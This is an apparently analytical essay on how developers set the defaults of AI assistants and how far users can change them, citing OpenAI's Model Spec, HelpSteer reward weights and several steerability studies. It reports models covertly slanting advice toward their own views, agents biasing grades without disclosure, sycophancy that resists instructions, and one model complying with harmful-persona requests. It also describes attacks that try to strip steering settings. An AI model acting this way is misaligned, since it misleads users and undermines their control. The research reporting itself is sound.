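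Whether people change a default probably depends on how long they spend thinking about the choice, and having plenty of time to make it is not enough. Madrian and Shea's employees had months to change their pension contributions, and most of those at the default stayed there. Someone who opens an assistant to fix a spreadsheet is thinking about the spreadsheet, and no deadline forces them to make a decision about the assistant's tone.

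The search experiment suggests that daily use does not necessarily weaken an assistant's default, even though each reply reminds users how the assistant behaves and gives them a chance to change it. The participants made about 11 searches a day, so they saw the results of their default far more often than anyone sees a pension statement, yet a large minority never reconsidered it. Frequent use helps people who notice something they dislike, but it may strengthen the default for everyone else by making it seem like how the product works.

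Asking people to choose has the most reliable effect, and an assistant's developer decides whether to ask. People who aren't asked may adjust slowly, as did the employees who had to phone their pension plan. The pension plan's default stayed the same while they adjusted, but an assistant's default may change several times in thirty months as new models replace old ones. A user who adjusts that slowly may never catch up with the current default.

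## Defaults in AI assistants

ChatGPT's default style changed at least five times in the first five months of 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a more conversational tone in January, a more measured one in February, changes to tone and flow in early March, fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe" two weeks later, and fewer long or bullet-heavy replies in May. Users of the standard Instant models who left the settings alone got each change without asking for it. The notes explain these changes only briefly. Nvidia's research papers show in more detail how a team settles on a default.

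### Defaults chosen by a benchmark

The first HelpSteer model's defaults, 4 for most attributes and 0 for creativity, humour and toxicity, described unusual text. The average response in the dataset scored 1.44 for complexity and 1.53 for verbosity, so a setting of 4 was about three standard deviations above average for complexity and 2.7 above for verbosity. The team later cut both defaults to 2 because the outputs were better, which put them close to the averages in the new data, 1.70 for complexity and 2.00 for verbosity.

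The default of zero for creativity is harder to explain from the data. In the Open Assistant conversations, creativity scores had a positive correlation of 0.34 with quality scores, while the correlation for humour was slightly negative. Wang and colleagues thought creativity was useful for writing stories but not for classifying text, and potentially harmful in formal business settings. One default had to cover all of these uses, and the team chose the value that suited business settings. A user who asked the model for a story would therefore get the lowest creativity setting unless they changed it.

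*HelpSteer2* also describes two models that have no attribute settings. To train them, the team combined the reward model's scores into one number:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

For one model, the team generated ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, scored them with this formula, and trained the model to prefer the best of each ten to the worst. The team trained the other model by reinforcement learning, using the formula's score as the reward. They chose these weights because they best separated good answers from bad ones in RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks for testing reward models, each with a prompt, a response that counts as better and one that counts as worse.

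The team set the values for everyone using those two models by looking for the weights that did best on a benchmark. Suppose one answer to a tax question is correct but muddled, and scores 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 2 for coherence. Another is clear but contains a mistake, and scores 3, 3 and 4. The clear answer wins by 6.15 to 6.05. If the weight on coherence had been 0.35 instead of 0.45, the correct answer would have won by 5.85 to 5.75. Many people would have a view on which answer they would rather receive.

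RewardBench was designed to compare reward models, not to decide which answers people should get. It marks one answer to each prompt as better, so it can't reflect that two users might reasonably want different answers. Its overall score gives equal weight to chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, which is itself a choice. Nvidia still chose to tune its weights on this benchmark, and an equally careful company using a different one might have arrived at different values.

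Complexity and verbosity don't appear in the formula, so it gives the same value to a long answer and a short one with the same three scores. The trained models' typical response length came from the model that the team started with. That model averaged 1,514 characters per response, and the two trained with the formula averaged 1,492 and 1,497. A starting model that the team had fine-tuned on Open Assistant conversations averaged 676. The default length therefore depended mostly on which example conversations the team had used, and other AI models had written about 93% of those.

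The weights also did not reliably predict how the finished models behaved. Correctness had the largest weight, but the model's score on TruthfulQA, the test of factual accuracy, fell from 0.603 to 0.563 after reinforcement learning. The team suspects that its training prompts included too few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses.

### Written defaults and hard bounds

OpenAI sets out many of its defaults in the Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. It also contains hard bounds, which no user setting or instruction can change. The *Model Spec* (2025), in its 27 October version, separates defaults from hard bounds by giving every rule a level of authority. In this document, a "developer" is a customer who builds an application on OpenAI's models.

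| Level | Who can change the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Only OpenAI, by rewriting the document | No help with making biological weapons |
| System | Only OpenAI, which can also use hidden messages | Rules that depend on the user's age |
| Developer | The company that builds the application | The output format an application needs |
| User | The user or that company, by asking explicitly | Staying objective |
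| Guideline | The user or that company, by asking or through context | Not swearing |

Root and system rules are hard bounds for everyone outside OpenAI. The two levels had equal authority until September 2025, when OpenAI separated them to make clear which rules nothing in a conversation could override. Another company's instructions are also a hard bound for people using its application, because they outrank the user's. OpenAI gives these companies wide latitude and trusts that any company that restricts people too much will lose customers to competitors.

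The lowest two levels are both defaults, but a user can override one implicitly and the other only with an explicit instruction. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing, while the model stays objective unless the user tells it not to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that defaults of the second kind "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", and that an explicit instruction keeps the change visible to the person who made it.

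OpenAI argues that written defaults are useful because requests leave a lot open. Someone who asks for code may want an explanation with it or only code that runs. A capable model could try to work out which they want from general principles every time, but its behaviour would be harder to predict.

The 2025 document adds that customisation and personalisation in ChatGPT should never override anything above the guideline level. This may be partly why the Characteristics menu covers only tone and formatting. A setting for how readily the model disagrees would come close to the rules on objectivity and flattery, which are one level above guidelines. But OpenAI's argument for explicit instructions is not a reason to exclude such a setting, since choosing "disagree with me more" from a menu is as explicit as typing it.

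Dozens of OpenAI employees have contributed text to the Model Spec, a group from across the company approves the final version, and the company takes public comments into account. Unlike a search for the best weights on a benchmark, this process produces reasons that outsiders can read and dispute. OpenAI has also committed to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. However, the document describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match it, so the defaults users get may differ from the documented ones.

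### The October 2026 reorganisation

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

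OpenAI's updated Model Spec keeps the division between bounds and defaults. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. Users can still explicitly override user-level rules, and context can still override guidelines. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

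OpenAI's biggest change to its defaults was to drop most of its detailed style guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style should now adapt to people's preferences, while stronger defaults such as objectivity stay. A user can ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it guesses the user would like to hear it.

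ChatGPT still has a default manner after OpenAI deletes the written description of it, because training determines how long and how warm its first reply to a new user is. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, an earlier version of the Model Spec described the default manner as warm, empathetic and helpful. Outsiders could compare the model with that description. Now that most of the detail is gone, they have less to check against.

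For a returning user, the default can become a guess based on earlier conversations. A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec covers such guesses. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. If a user asks how the model used what it knows about them, it should answer fully and accurately.

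Keep rates are less informative under this arrangement, because two people who have never opened the settings may get different styles, each fitted to the person. If the guesses are good, people who do nothing get roughly what they would have chosen, and the relocation argument is somewhat weaker. The developer still decides what counts as evidence of a preference. If a model treated politeness as a sign that the user wants warmth, some users would get a warmer assistant than they wanted and could not trace the warmth to any setting.

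OpenAI also changes which rules are bounds and which are defaults. The October 2026 version lowered a rule about controlling side effects, such as irreversible changes an AI agent makes during a task, from root level to user level. A year earlier, OpenAI had added a root-level section on users' ties to other people, which discourages language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. After that, a user who asked for a companion that encouraged such reliance could no longer get one. There are good reasons for that rule, but OpenAI decided whether users could override it.

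Mowshowitz's main complaint about the deletions is that OpenAI called them matters of style. The deleted material included two user-level sections, on loving humanity and on being curious, which he says were not about style and which he would have preferred to see promoted. His objection applies to style settings in general, because a company that classifies a quality as style has already decided that it isn't one of the system's values.

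### What OpenAI's usage figures show

OpenAI has published a few figures on how people respond when a default changes. Some of its models reason through a problem before answering, which is slower but usually better for hard questions. Before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, people who wanted a reasoning model in place of the standard GPT-4o had to pick it from a list. GPT-5 became the new default and switched between quick answers and longer reasoning automatically. Willison (2025) quotes figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the share of users who used a reasoning model each day:

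| Users | Before GPT-5 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Under 1% | 7% |
| Plus (a paid plan) | 7% | 24% |

If automatic switching caused the whole increase, changing the default moved about 17% of Plus users and a little over 6% of free users. The effect would be smaller than the 27-point average that Jachimowicz and colleagues found for yes-or-no choices, but still large for a feature that Plus users could already have selected themselves.

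However, publicity around the launch would have led people to try the new model, and OpenAI was changing its usage limits at about the same time. Users could also still select the reasoning version by hand, so the 24% includes people who chose it as well as those whose questions were sent there automatically. OpenAI gave no figures for a comparison group that kept the old list. The increase is therefore an upper limit on the new default's effect in those first days only if nothing else reduced use.

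The figures from before the launch are more informative because, as Willison points out, they show how few people used the list to move up from GPT-4o. On a typical day, 93% of Plus users didn't use the reasoning models included in their paid plan. Some of them may not have known what the other names on the list meant. Others may have wanted quick answers, and a later change gives this explanation some support. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of its reasoning model because it had observed that users preferred faster responses.

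That update also unintentionally shortened the model's thinking time on Extended, the setting for users who want it to think for longer. OpenAI didn't restore it until 4 February, 25 days later. These users had actively chosen a setting other than the default, but OpenAI still determined how long the model thought on that setting.

GPT-4o is the second case. OpenAI withdrew it when GPT-5 came out, brought it back for paying customers after complaints, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) justified the retirement by reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The model had been the default six months earlier, so this small share looks like strong evidence that defaults shape which model people use.

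The published 0.1% is a share of all users, though, and free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. If 5% of users had been able to choose it, the share among them would have been 2%, which is still low. Newer models had also improved, so many people may have left GPT-4o because they preferred its successors. A daily figure also undercounts people who went back to it only once a week.

A small share of users can include people who care a great deal, and 0.1% of every 100 million daily users is 100,000 people. The paying customers who complained told OpenAI they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style and needed more time to move creative work to another model. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for about six months. It also credits their objections to the new default with shaping the personality of later models and ChatGPT's controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

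Low use can also become a reason to remove an alternative. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire two more models, o3 and GPT-4.5, as "older models with limited usage". At that point only paying users could reach them, and only through the model settings. Few people are likely to use an option that is hard to find, and once it is removed everybody uses the default. OpenAI may have had an ordinary reason to retire the models, since running old ones costs money, but the usage figures don't measure how many people would have chosen them from a more prominent list.

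Altman's figures and the GPT-4o figure measure which model people use. They don't show how many users have changed the Warm or Enthusiastic settings, or have written custom instructions, the standing requests that ChatGPT applies to every conversation. It is reasonable to expect that most users keep the defaults for these settings, based on evidence from pensions, search engines and model choice, but the figures on model use don't justify estimating what share do.

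People who use several assistants face several sets of defaults. Someone who turns down the warmth in ChatGPT will still get Gemini's default warmth. In Kaye's *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?*, a survey of 1,000 Americans who had used a chatbot in the past week, respondents had regularly used an average of 4.2 chatbots. The median respondent used only one every day, however, so for many people a single menu matters far more than the others.

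### How people configure coding assistants

Many programmers seem to change their AI tools' settings, though they might be expected to change more settings than most people. Koshchenko, Zakharov and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable AI Coding Assistants*, surveyed 56 professional developers about their coding assistants. Ten (17.9%) said they actively customised their tools, and 28 (50%) said they tweaked a few options. Five (8.9%) hadn't known that they could configure an assistant.

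Taken at face value, the survey shows that about two-thirds of these developers had moved away from at least one default. With 56 respondents, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, but the selection of participants is a bigger problem. Researchers at the software company JetBrains invited 3,000 people from its research panel, and fewer than 2% completed the survey. People who enjoy adjusting software were probably more likely to answer. All respondents had at least three years of professional experience and a year of using AI assistants, and 79% used AI tools daily. The result shows that a group of expert users can depart from defaults in large numbers, but it is weak evidence about casual users of assistants such as ChatGPT.

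Counting the people who change settings can also give a different picture from counting the settings they change. Suppose an assistant has 20 settings and every user changes two of them. No user has kept all the defaults, but 90% of the settings are still at their default. Half of the developers in the survey said they tweaked only a few options, so they could count as people who customise their tools even if they left most settings at the default. The survey is therefore compatible with the claim in the relocation argument, which is only that most users leave most settings alone.

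Koshchenko and colleagues also asked about 33 possible settings, including some that existing tools lacked. Participants rated a setting as moderately or very useful 72.6% of the time, but said it existed in their tools only 35.6% of the time. The gap was wide for response length, which 91% considered useful and only about 29% believed they could set. Some of these settings did exist, but were scattered across account pages, editor menus and project files. A developer who keeps the default response length because they can't find the control hasn't shown a preference for that length.

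Users were least interested in personal settings. Only 21% saw a use for telling the assistant their gender or pronouns, and 36% for giving it a job title. They cared more about what the assistant produced and how much they could trust it. This is some evidence that a menu of personality settings does not cover what users most want to change, at least at work.

Seven of the developers then took part in design sessions and arranged the settings they wanted on a mock control panel. They put 66% of the settings in a main window and 14% in a quick-access panel beside the chat, and left out the remaining 20%. All seven said they wanted to choose the settings that govern the code itself only once per project. Koshchenko and colleagues cite a study of 401 open-source projects in which programmers had done something similar by writing standing rules for the coding tool Cursor. People who work this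 way keep defaults they wrote themselves for months, so a company that counted only how often users open the settings would mistake them for people who had never made a choice.

By contrast, six of the seven developers wanted the control for choosing a model close at hand, because they changed models to suit the task. Yet four of the seven also liked the idea of an assistant that picked the model for them, and one of those four wanted it to consider the task and their budget. GPT-5's automatic switching does part of this. Whoever builds such a feature must decide how much extra time or money a better answer is worth, and these developers were willing to leave that decision to the software even though they like to be in control.

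## Ways round the menu

ChatGPT has no setting for how readily it disagrees, but a user can type "tell me when my reasoning is weak" and save it as a custom instruction. The most serious objection to the relocation argument is that users can describe any quality in ordinary language, so a menu with four entries need not limit them. If typed instructions work well enough, the argument's fifth claim is false.

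There are other ways round a menu besides typing. Some researchers are trying to let users define their own attributes, and dissatisfied users can switch to another model.

### Typing instructions

Anyone who can write a sentence can use this route, though early tests found that it worked unevenly. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, tested six models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft on 32 persona dimensions, such as agreeableness. They told a model to abide by one or more principles, then asked whether it would say various other things that an agreeable or disagreeable person might say. For each direction they calculated an index:

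index = (unsteered model's distance from the extreme − steered model's distance from it) / distance between the two extremes

As a simplified example, suppose a model gives the agreeable answer 80% of the time. If an instruction to be disagreeable lowers this to 50%, the index is 0.3 out of a possible 0.8. For an instruction to be more agreeable, the index can't exceed 0.2, because the rate can only rise from 80% to 100%. A low index can therefore reflect either resistance or little room to move, and Miehling and colleagues found both. With one principle in the prompt, Llama 3 8B averaged 0.22 when steered towards more of a trait and 0.56 when steered towards less of it. IBM's Granite 7B averaged only 0.05 and 0.16.

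The more advanced models in that test moved further, and much newer ones respond strongly. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models dilemmas that set one basic value against another, such as security against self-direction. They asked each model to argue for one side, to decide with no side assigned, and to argue for the other side. In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest when the model argued for it, lower when no side was assigned, and lowest when the model argued for the opposing value. They also told two models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, to treat a single value as their supreme principle. The chosen value came first in all 20 cases, even when it was power, which the two models had ranked ninth and tenth without the instruction.

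This is good evidence that a user can change a model's priorities with words, but the instruction was far blunter than most people would want. Someone who cares a little more than average about privacy doesn't want an assistant that cares about nothing else. Steerability also varies by model. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports that persona prompts reliably changed three models' answers to a moral questionnaire but could not change other models' answers at all. Prompting also fails to reverse some evaluations. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues invited criticism of self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), none of the ten models criticised either value on average, although all ten criticised pleasure and tradition.

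Instructions can also wear off. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, ran 100 scripted conversations of 100 turns each through three models. They repeated every conversation with no added instruction, with an instruction to be sarcastic, and with one to be helpful but cold and impersonal. A language model calibrated on human ratings scored the 90,000 replies on 7-point scales. The table gives the average distance between the instructed style and the same model's default:

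| Model | Cold, early turns | Cold, late turns | Sarcastic, early turns | Sarcastic, late turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 | 2.78 | 1.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 | 3.80 | 3.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.61 | 2.12 | 2.84 | 1.12 |

Reani and colleagues call the erosion of the cold style "affective default lock-in", which is a strong name for a loss of 15% to 28% over a very long conversation. A user who noticed the drift could repeat the instruction, and the three models tested are well behind current ones. But the drift was about twice as large in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health as in those about entertainment, and some people have good reason to want a detached assistant for those more serious subjects.

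### What people gain by customising

For *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026), Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues surveyed 169 people in the United States and Britain who had customised an assistant in a lasting way, such as by writing custom instructions or building their own version of a chatbot. Most (83%) wanted a more useful assistant, and 79% described better support as a result, mainly with practical tasks. Some wanted qualities that ChatGPT's menu omits. About a fifth wanted more pushback, and about a quarter wanted an assistant they could trust, which often meant one that cited sources or admitted what it didn't know. A few made the assistant colder, one of them to feel "a bit more in control".

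About 70% of participants revised their first attempt. One participant found recent models "awfully sycophantic" and tried more than once to stop the flattery, but reported that the model was "quite resistant to my instructions". It also kept ending its replies with offers to do more.

Skjuve and colleagues argue that users can feel more in control than they are, because the provider still fixes the model's capabilities, safety mechanisms and system-level instructions. They call this pseudo-autonomy. Some participants trusted their assistant more because they had set its tone, sources or boundaries themselves, but users can't easily tell which behaviours come from their own instructions and which the provider built in. The survey found that people who customise their assistant feel more in control, but the researchers couldn't tell how often that feeling was mistaken because they relied on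 people's accounts and never observed the assistants.

### Opinions that users can't see

An instruction can correct only what a user has noticed. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, measured an influence that would be hard to notice. They took 220 contested questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software and trust in AI, and made six models choose a side on each. In fresh conversations, they then asked each model to do one of three things:

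- argue for a stated side;
- discuss the question as a hypothetical with a user who leaned towards one side;
- advise a user who leaned towards one side and faced the decision in real life.

Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to 4, and the researchers set the signs so that a positive score favoured the side the model had chosen. Let s₁ be the score when the prompt favours the model's side, and s₂ the score when it favours the other. Then

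own influence = (s₁ + s₂) / 2

ask influence = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

A model that just follows the user scores 4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and its ask influence is 4. A model that scores 3 and 1 has an own influence of 2 and an ask influence of 1, and its reply favours its own side even when the user leans the other way.

All six models argued for either side when the researchers asked them to. Ask influence averaged 3.87 and own influence was close to zero. The models followed the user less closely in hypotheticals, and even less closely when giving advice. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B still mostly followed the user, Grok 4.6 moved towards its own side, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. All six favoured their own side more than four times as strongly on moral questions as on policy.

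In the hypotheticals, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly when the user disagreed with the model's choice, compared with 16% when the user agreed. Of the replies that argued against the user, 85% didn't mention that the model had a view. Claude Sonnet 5 said it had one in 42% of such replies, and Grok did in 1%.

Users can sometimes see a model's view even when the model doesn't disclose it as its own. Grok rarely called its verdict its own opinion, but it gave one in nearly every reply, so a user could see that it disagreed. In this study, a model's "position" is only the answer it gives when forced to choose, and language models did all the scoring.

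These results partly support the free-text objection and partly weaken it. A user who suspects a slant can ask for the strongest case for each side and will get both at full strength, but one who only asks for help deciding gets whatever mixture the vendor's training has produced. Pradhan and colleagues used a single template for each kind of request, so they didn't test whether telling the model to leave its view out of its advice would work.

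In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on coding agents, asking them to grade texts that one model had written but that were labelled with different models' names. All the agents gave higher grades to texts labelled with the names of more capable models. The same instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. The agents mostly gave users no sign that the names had affected the grades.

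### Attributes that users define

A typed instruction competes with everything else in the conversation. *Steerable by Design* describes a way to give a user's own attribute a separate input. The reasoning starts from how an ordinary language model predicts the next word:

p(next word | text so far) = Σ_f p(next word | text so far, f) · p(f | text so far)

Here f is a kind of text, such as encyclopaedia prose or forum chat. The model has to infer f from the text so far, so whoever writes the text can change f. A few chatty sentences, for example, make more chat likely. That could help explain why Reani and colleagues' cold assistants became warmer. If f is given as a separate input, the model doesn't have to infer it, and the last factor drops out.

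To build such an input, the researchers labelled every segment of the training text using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They started with 65,536 features, removed those that were unclear, too rare or too common, and grouped and selected from the rest to get 844 units, each with a description. Their model, Mancelle-3B, received the units for each segment through its own encoder throughout pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The part of the model that writes text can read this encoder but can't change it. The researchers call the method conditional pretraining.

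A user can define an attribute with examples or with one sentence. With examples, software compares the units active in responses that have the attribute with those active in responses that lack it. With a sentence, software has to infer the right units from their descriptions. Simple matching produced settings with a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to those derived from examples, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. A learned correction raised this to 0.41 for attributes it wasn't trained on.

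The researchers tested how well attributes survived when someone added text designed to remove them. In one attack, a language model proposed and refined the text. In another, they trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning:

| Model and method | Strength kept under the first attack | Attributes the trained attacker removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle-3B, from a sentence | 88% | 1 of 33 |
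| Pythia-2.8B, trained to follow steering instructions | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia-2.8B, trained to follow a list of attributes and levels | 73% | 11 of 33 |

Ordinary prompts on two stronger models, Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, kept only 26% and 19% of their strength under the first attack. Most of that gap can't be due to the separate input, because Pythia, trained on the same steered conversations but without a separate input, kept 85%. The separate input made a much clearer difference against the trained attacker.

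Mancelle is far from being a usable assistant. It scored 35% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 57% for Qwen2.5-3B, which was trained on over 20 times as much text. Its users also still depend on the developer's choice of attributes, because they build their own from the developer's 844 units. If no combination of those units separates candour from rudeness, users can't separate the two by writing a description. Still, 844 units restrict users far less than a menu of four settings.

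Robustness helps whoever controls the separate input. The attacker in these tests typed text to try to override a setting, as dissatisfied chatbot users do. If a company kept the separate input for itself and left users with only the text box, the same design would weaken users' typed instructions.

### Changing the provider

A user who switches to a competitor exchanges all of one developer's choices for another's, and the differences can be large. On policy questions, a user who dislikes Grok's manner of advising could move to a model that follows the user or one that gives no verdict. Models also differ in what they refuse. When Reani and colleagues separately tried an instruction to be psychologically harmful, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini blocked or refused all 100 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with all 100.

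The threat of leaving could also improve the defaults of the assistant a user already has. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, worked out when competition between self-interested providers would serve a user as well as a perfectly aligned assistant. Their condition is that some weighted mixture of the providers' interests comes close to the user's:

|Σ_i w_i · U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

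Here u(a, y) is how much the user benefits from action a when the facts are y, and U_i(a, y) is how much provider i benefits. The weights w_i can't be negative, c is a constant, and ε is the largest gap allowed. Suppose every provider gains when the user is better off, but one also gains from flattering users and another gains equally from criticising them. Weighting these two providers equally cancels their biases and leaves only the user's interest. If both gain from flattery, every mixture rewards flattery and the condition fails.

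In one version of the model, the user tries every assistant, works out which would be most useful, and then uses only that one. When the condition holds, competition for that user leads to nearly the result that a perfectly aligned assistant would give. Most users don't compare assistants this thoroughly. The condition is easier to meet when providers differ, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Models differ widely in their policy advice, but all ten models that Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested gave security a higher priority when forced into an urgent choice, and the cold style faded in all three that Reani and colleagues tested. Competition may therefore do more about political slant than about warmth.

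It is hard to judge how easily people can switch between AI assistants. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that only 17.6% of respondents used a single AI platform and took this as a sign that switching is easy, although its sample was unusually interested in technology. Trying a second assistant is also different from relying on it. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) separates the two by counting the tasks people send to more than one assistant.

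*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) points out that users who leave an assistant lose what it has learned about them and have to teach a new one. Customising can make leaving harder still. Some of Skjuve and colleagues' participants felt a responsibility to keep using their assistant because they had put work into it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that AI agents will take over the work of moving between services, so the remaining obstacles will include data that customers can't export. A user can copy custom instructions to a rival in seconds, but may have no way to transfer what an assistant has inferred from a year of conversations.

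### Open-weight models and third-party services

People who run an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, can change more than its prompt. Pradhan and colleagues took the three open-weight models in their study, found a direction in each one's activations that separated agreement with the user from disagreement, and pushed against it as the model wrote. In hypotheticals, Qwen's average score went from 1.29 in favour of its own side to 1.76 against it. Ministral also reversed, though about half of its replies were garbled at full strength, and Muse barely moved on the moral questions. Customers of a closed model can't do this because they lack access to its internals.

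A downloaded model also keeps its behaviour until its owner changes it, so no company can suddenly alter its defaults. The original developer's training still determines what the model does before anyone adjusts it, and retraining it takes skill and computing power. Miehling and colleagues note that retraining is often not feasible for users. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, describe fine-tuning as one of the more demanding ways for users to gain some influence over systems they mostly had no part in designing.

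A third-party service can do some of this work for people who lack the skill, by adding standing instructions, offering a longer menu, or sending each question to whichever model suits it. A service that uses a closed model has to work within the provider's hard bounds, and its instructions can lose their effect, as a user's do. Reani and colleagues gave their instructions as system prompts, the kind such a service would write, and treated them as the upper limit of what users or services could control. The service also chooses its own menu and defaults, so its customers depend on its choices instead of the developer's, or on both.

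### Motivated users and users who never look

Motivated users can remove most of the power a developer gains by leaving a quality off the menu if they type what they want and can recognise that quality in a reply. The relocation argument's fifth claim is therefore mostly wrong about such users on tone, length and open disagreement. It is stronger on slants they can't see, because they would have to compare several models or habitually ask for both sides. Running an open-weight model removes more of the developer's power than any other route, but few people can do it well. User-defined attributes remove little for now, because no major assistant offers anything like Mancelle's separate input.

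None of this directly helps someone who never thinks about how the assistant behaves, and there may be many such people. Skjuve and colleagues screened 1,071 people who reported experience with social AI, and excluded 858 (80%) because they didn't give a clear yes when asked whether they had personalised an AI companion in a lasting way. The true share of people who haven't personalised an assistant could be lower, since the word "companion" may have led people with custom instructions for work to answer no. The figure is still a sign that only a minority use custom instructions, even though they are free and need no technical skill.

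Users who don't complain or leave can benefit from those who do. For example, the customers who complained about losing GPT-4o influenced later models that everyone uses. Competition can also help, as long as a company has to offer everyone the same default. Once the default adapts to each person, the company can satisfy the users who might leave without changing anything for the rest.

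## Whether user control settles who decides

Motivated users can already get much of what a menu leaves out, which supports the view that each user should decide their own assistant's values. The best-known case for this view is OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023).

People had complained that ChatGPT's replies were politically biased or offensive, and OpenAI thought many of the complaints were valid. It had trained the model using reviewers who rated possible replies according to OpenAI's guidelines, so a small group set one manner for everyone. Kirk and colleagues describe two projects of the period, one in which five contractors supplied half of the data and another in which about 20 workers supplied 80%. They call the result "implicit personalisation", because a model that everyone uses ends up fitted to a few people's tastes.

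OpenAI proposed improving ChatGPT's default behavior so that as many people as possible would find it useful without adjusting anything. It also proposed letting users define their assistant's values within broad bounds, and seeking public input on both the defaults and the bounds.

If the plan worked, user control would settle most of the question of who decides. Two people who disagree about how blunt an assistant should be, or which political perspective it should write from, don't have to agree if each can have their own version. Only the bounds have to be the same for everyone. OpenAI accepted that this would mean allowing replies it strongly disagreed with.

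But the proposal leaves the bounds and the defaults undecided. OpenAI wrote that customisation should go up to "limits defined by society", and that "the challenge is defining what those bounds are". It added that making all of these decisions on its own would break its charter's commitment to avoid an undue concentration of power. So OpenAI accepted part of the relocation argument in 2023. It thought that user control needed a third element, public input, to settle who decides.

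### Ethics settings in self-driving cars

Philosophers and lawyers had already argued about user settings where lives were at stake. A self-driving car that can't avoid a collision might either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve and kill the person inside. The manufacturer could decide in advance what the car does, or give the owner a setting. Lin (2014), in *Here’s a Terrible Idea*, cites a survey in which 44% of respondents wanted a personal ethics setting and 12% wanted the manufacturer to decide.

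Lin, a philosopher, opposed such settings anyway. He thought a manufacturer that hoped to shift the blame to owners could still be liable for offering them the choice. He imagined a car that let its owner favour men over women, or the rich over the poor, in a crash. A victim could sue the manufacturer for creating an algorithm that made her a target and for letting the owner run it. If the company escaped liability, the owner would take on a responsibility that few people are ready for. An owner who had set the car months earlier to protect themselves at others' expense would have chosen that outcome deliberately, and would lack the good excuse of a driver who swerves in a panic.

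Others wanted to leave the choice to users. According to Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, Jason Millar had argued in 2015 that a technology can act as a "moral proxy" by carrying out a moral choice for someone, and that designers should try to let users make that choice. Contissa and colleagues worked out what a control of this kind might look like. Their knob runs from altruist through impartial to egoist. In the continuous version, the passenger gives their own life a weight of x and a pedestrian's life a weight of 1 − x. The car then compares two numbers and takes the course with the lower one:

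swerving: x · P(passenger dies)

staying on course: (1 − x) · P(pedestrian dies)

Suppose x is 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. The weighted risk is 0.30 (0.6 × 0.5) for swerving and 0.36 (0.4 × 0.9) for staying on course, so the car swerves. If the risk to the pedestrian is 70%, the weighted risk of staying on course drops to 0.28 and the car stays on course, although it would have swerved if the two lives had counted equally. At an x of 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death.

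Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept that last result. They leave each legal system to decide how selfish a setting may be, and agree with Lin that a manufacturer would be liable for a knob that exceeded that limit. Choosing a cap is itself a large moral decision. With the knob set to x, the car stays on course whenever the pedestrian's risk is less than x / (1 − x) times the passenger's. A cap of 0.75 would therefore let passengers impose up to three times their own risk on a pedestrian, and a cap of 0.95 would let them impose up to 19 times.

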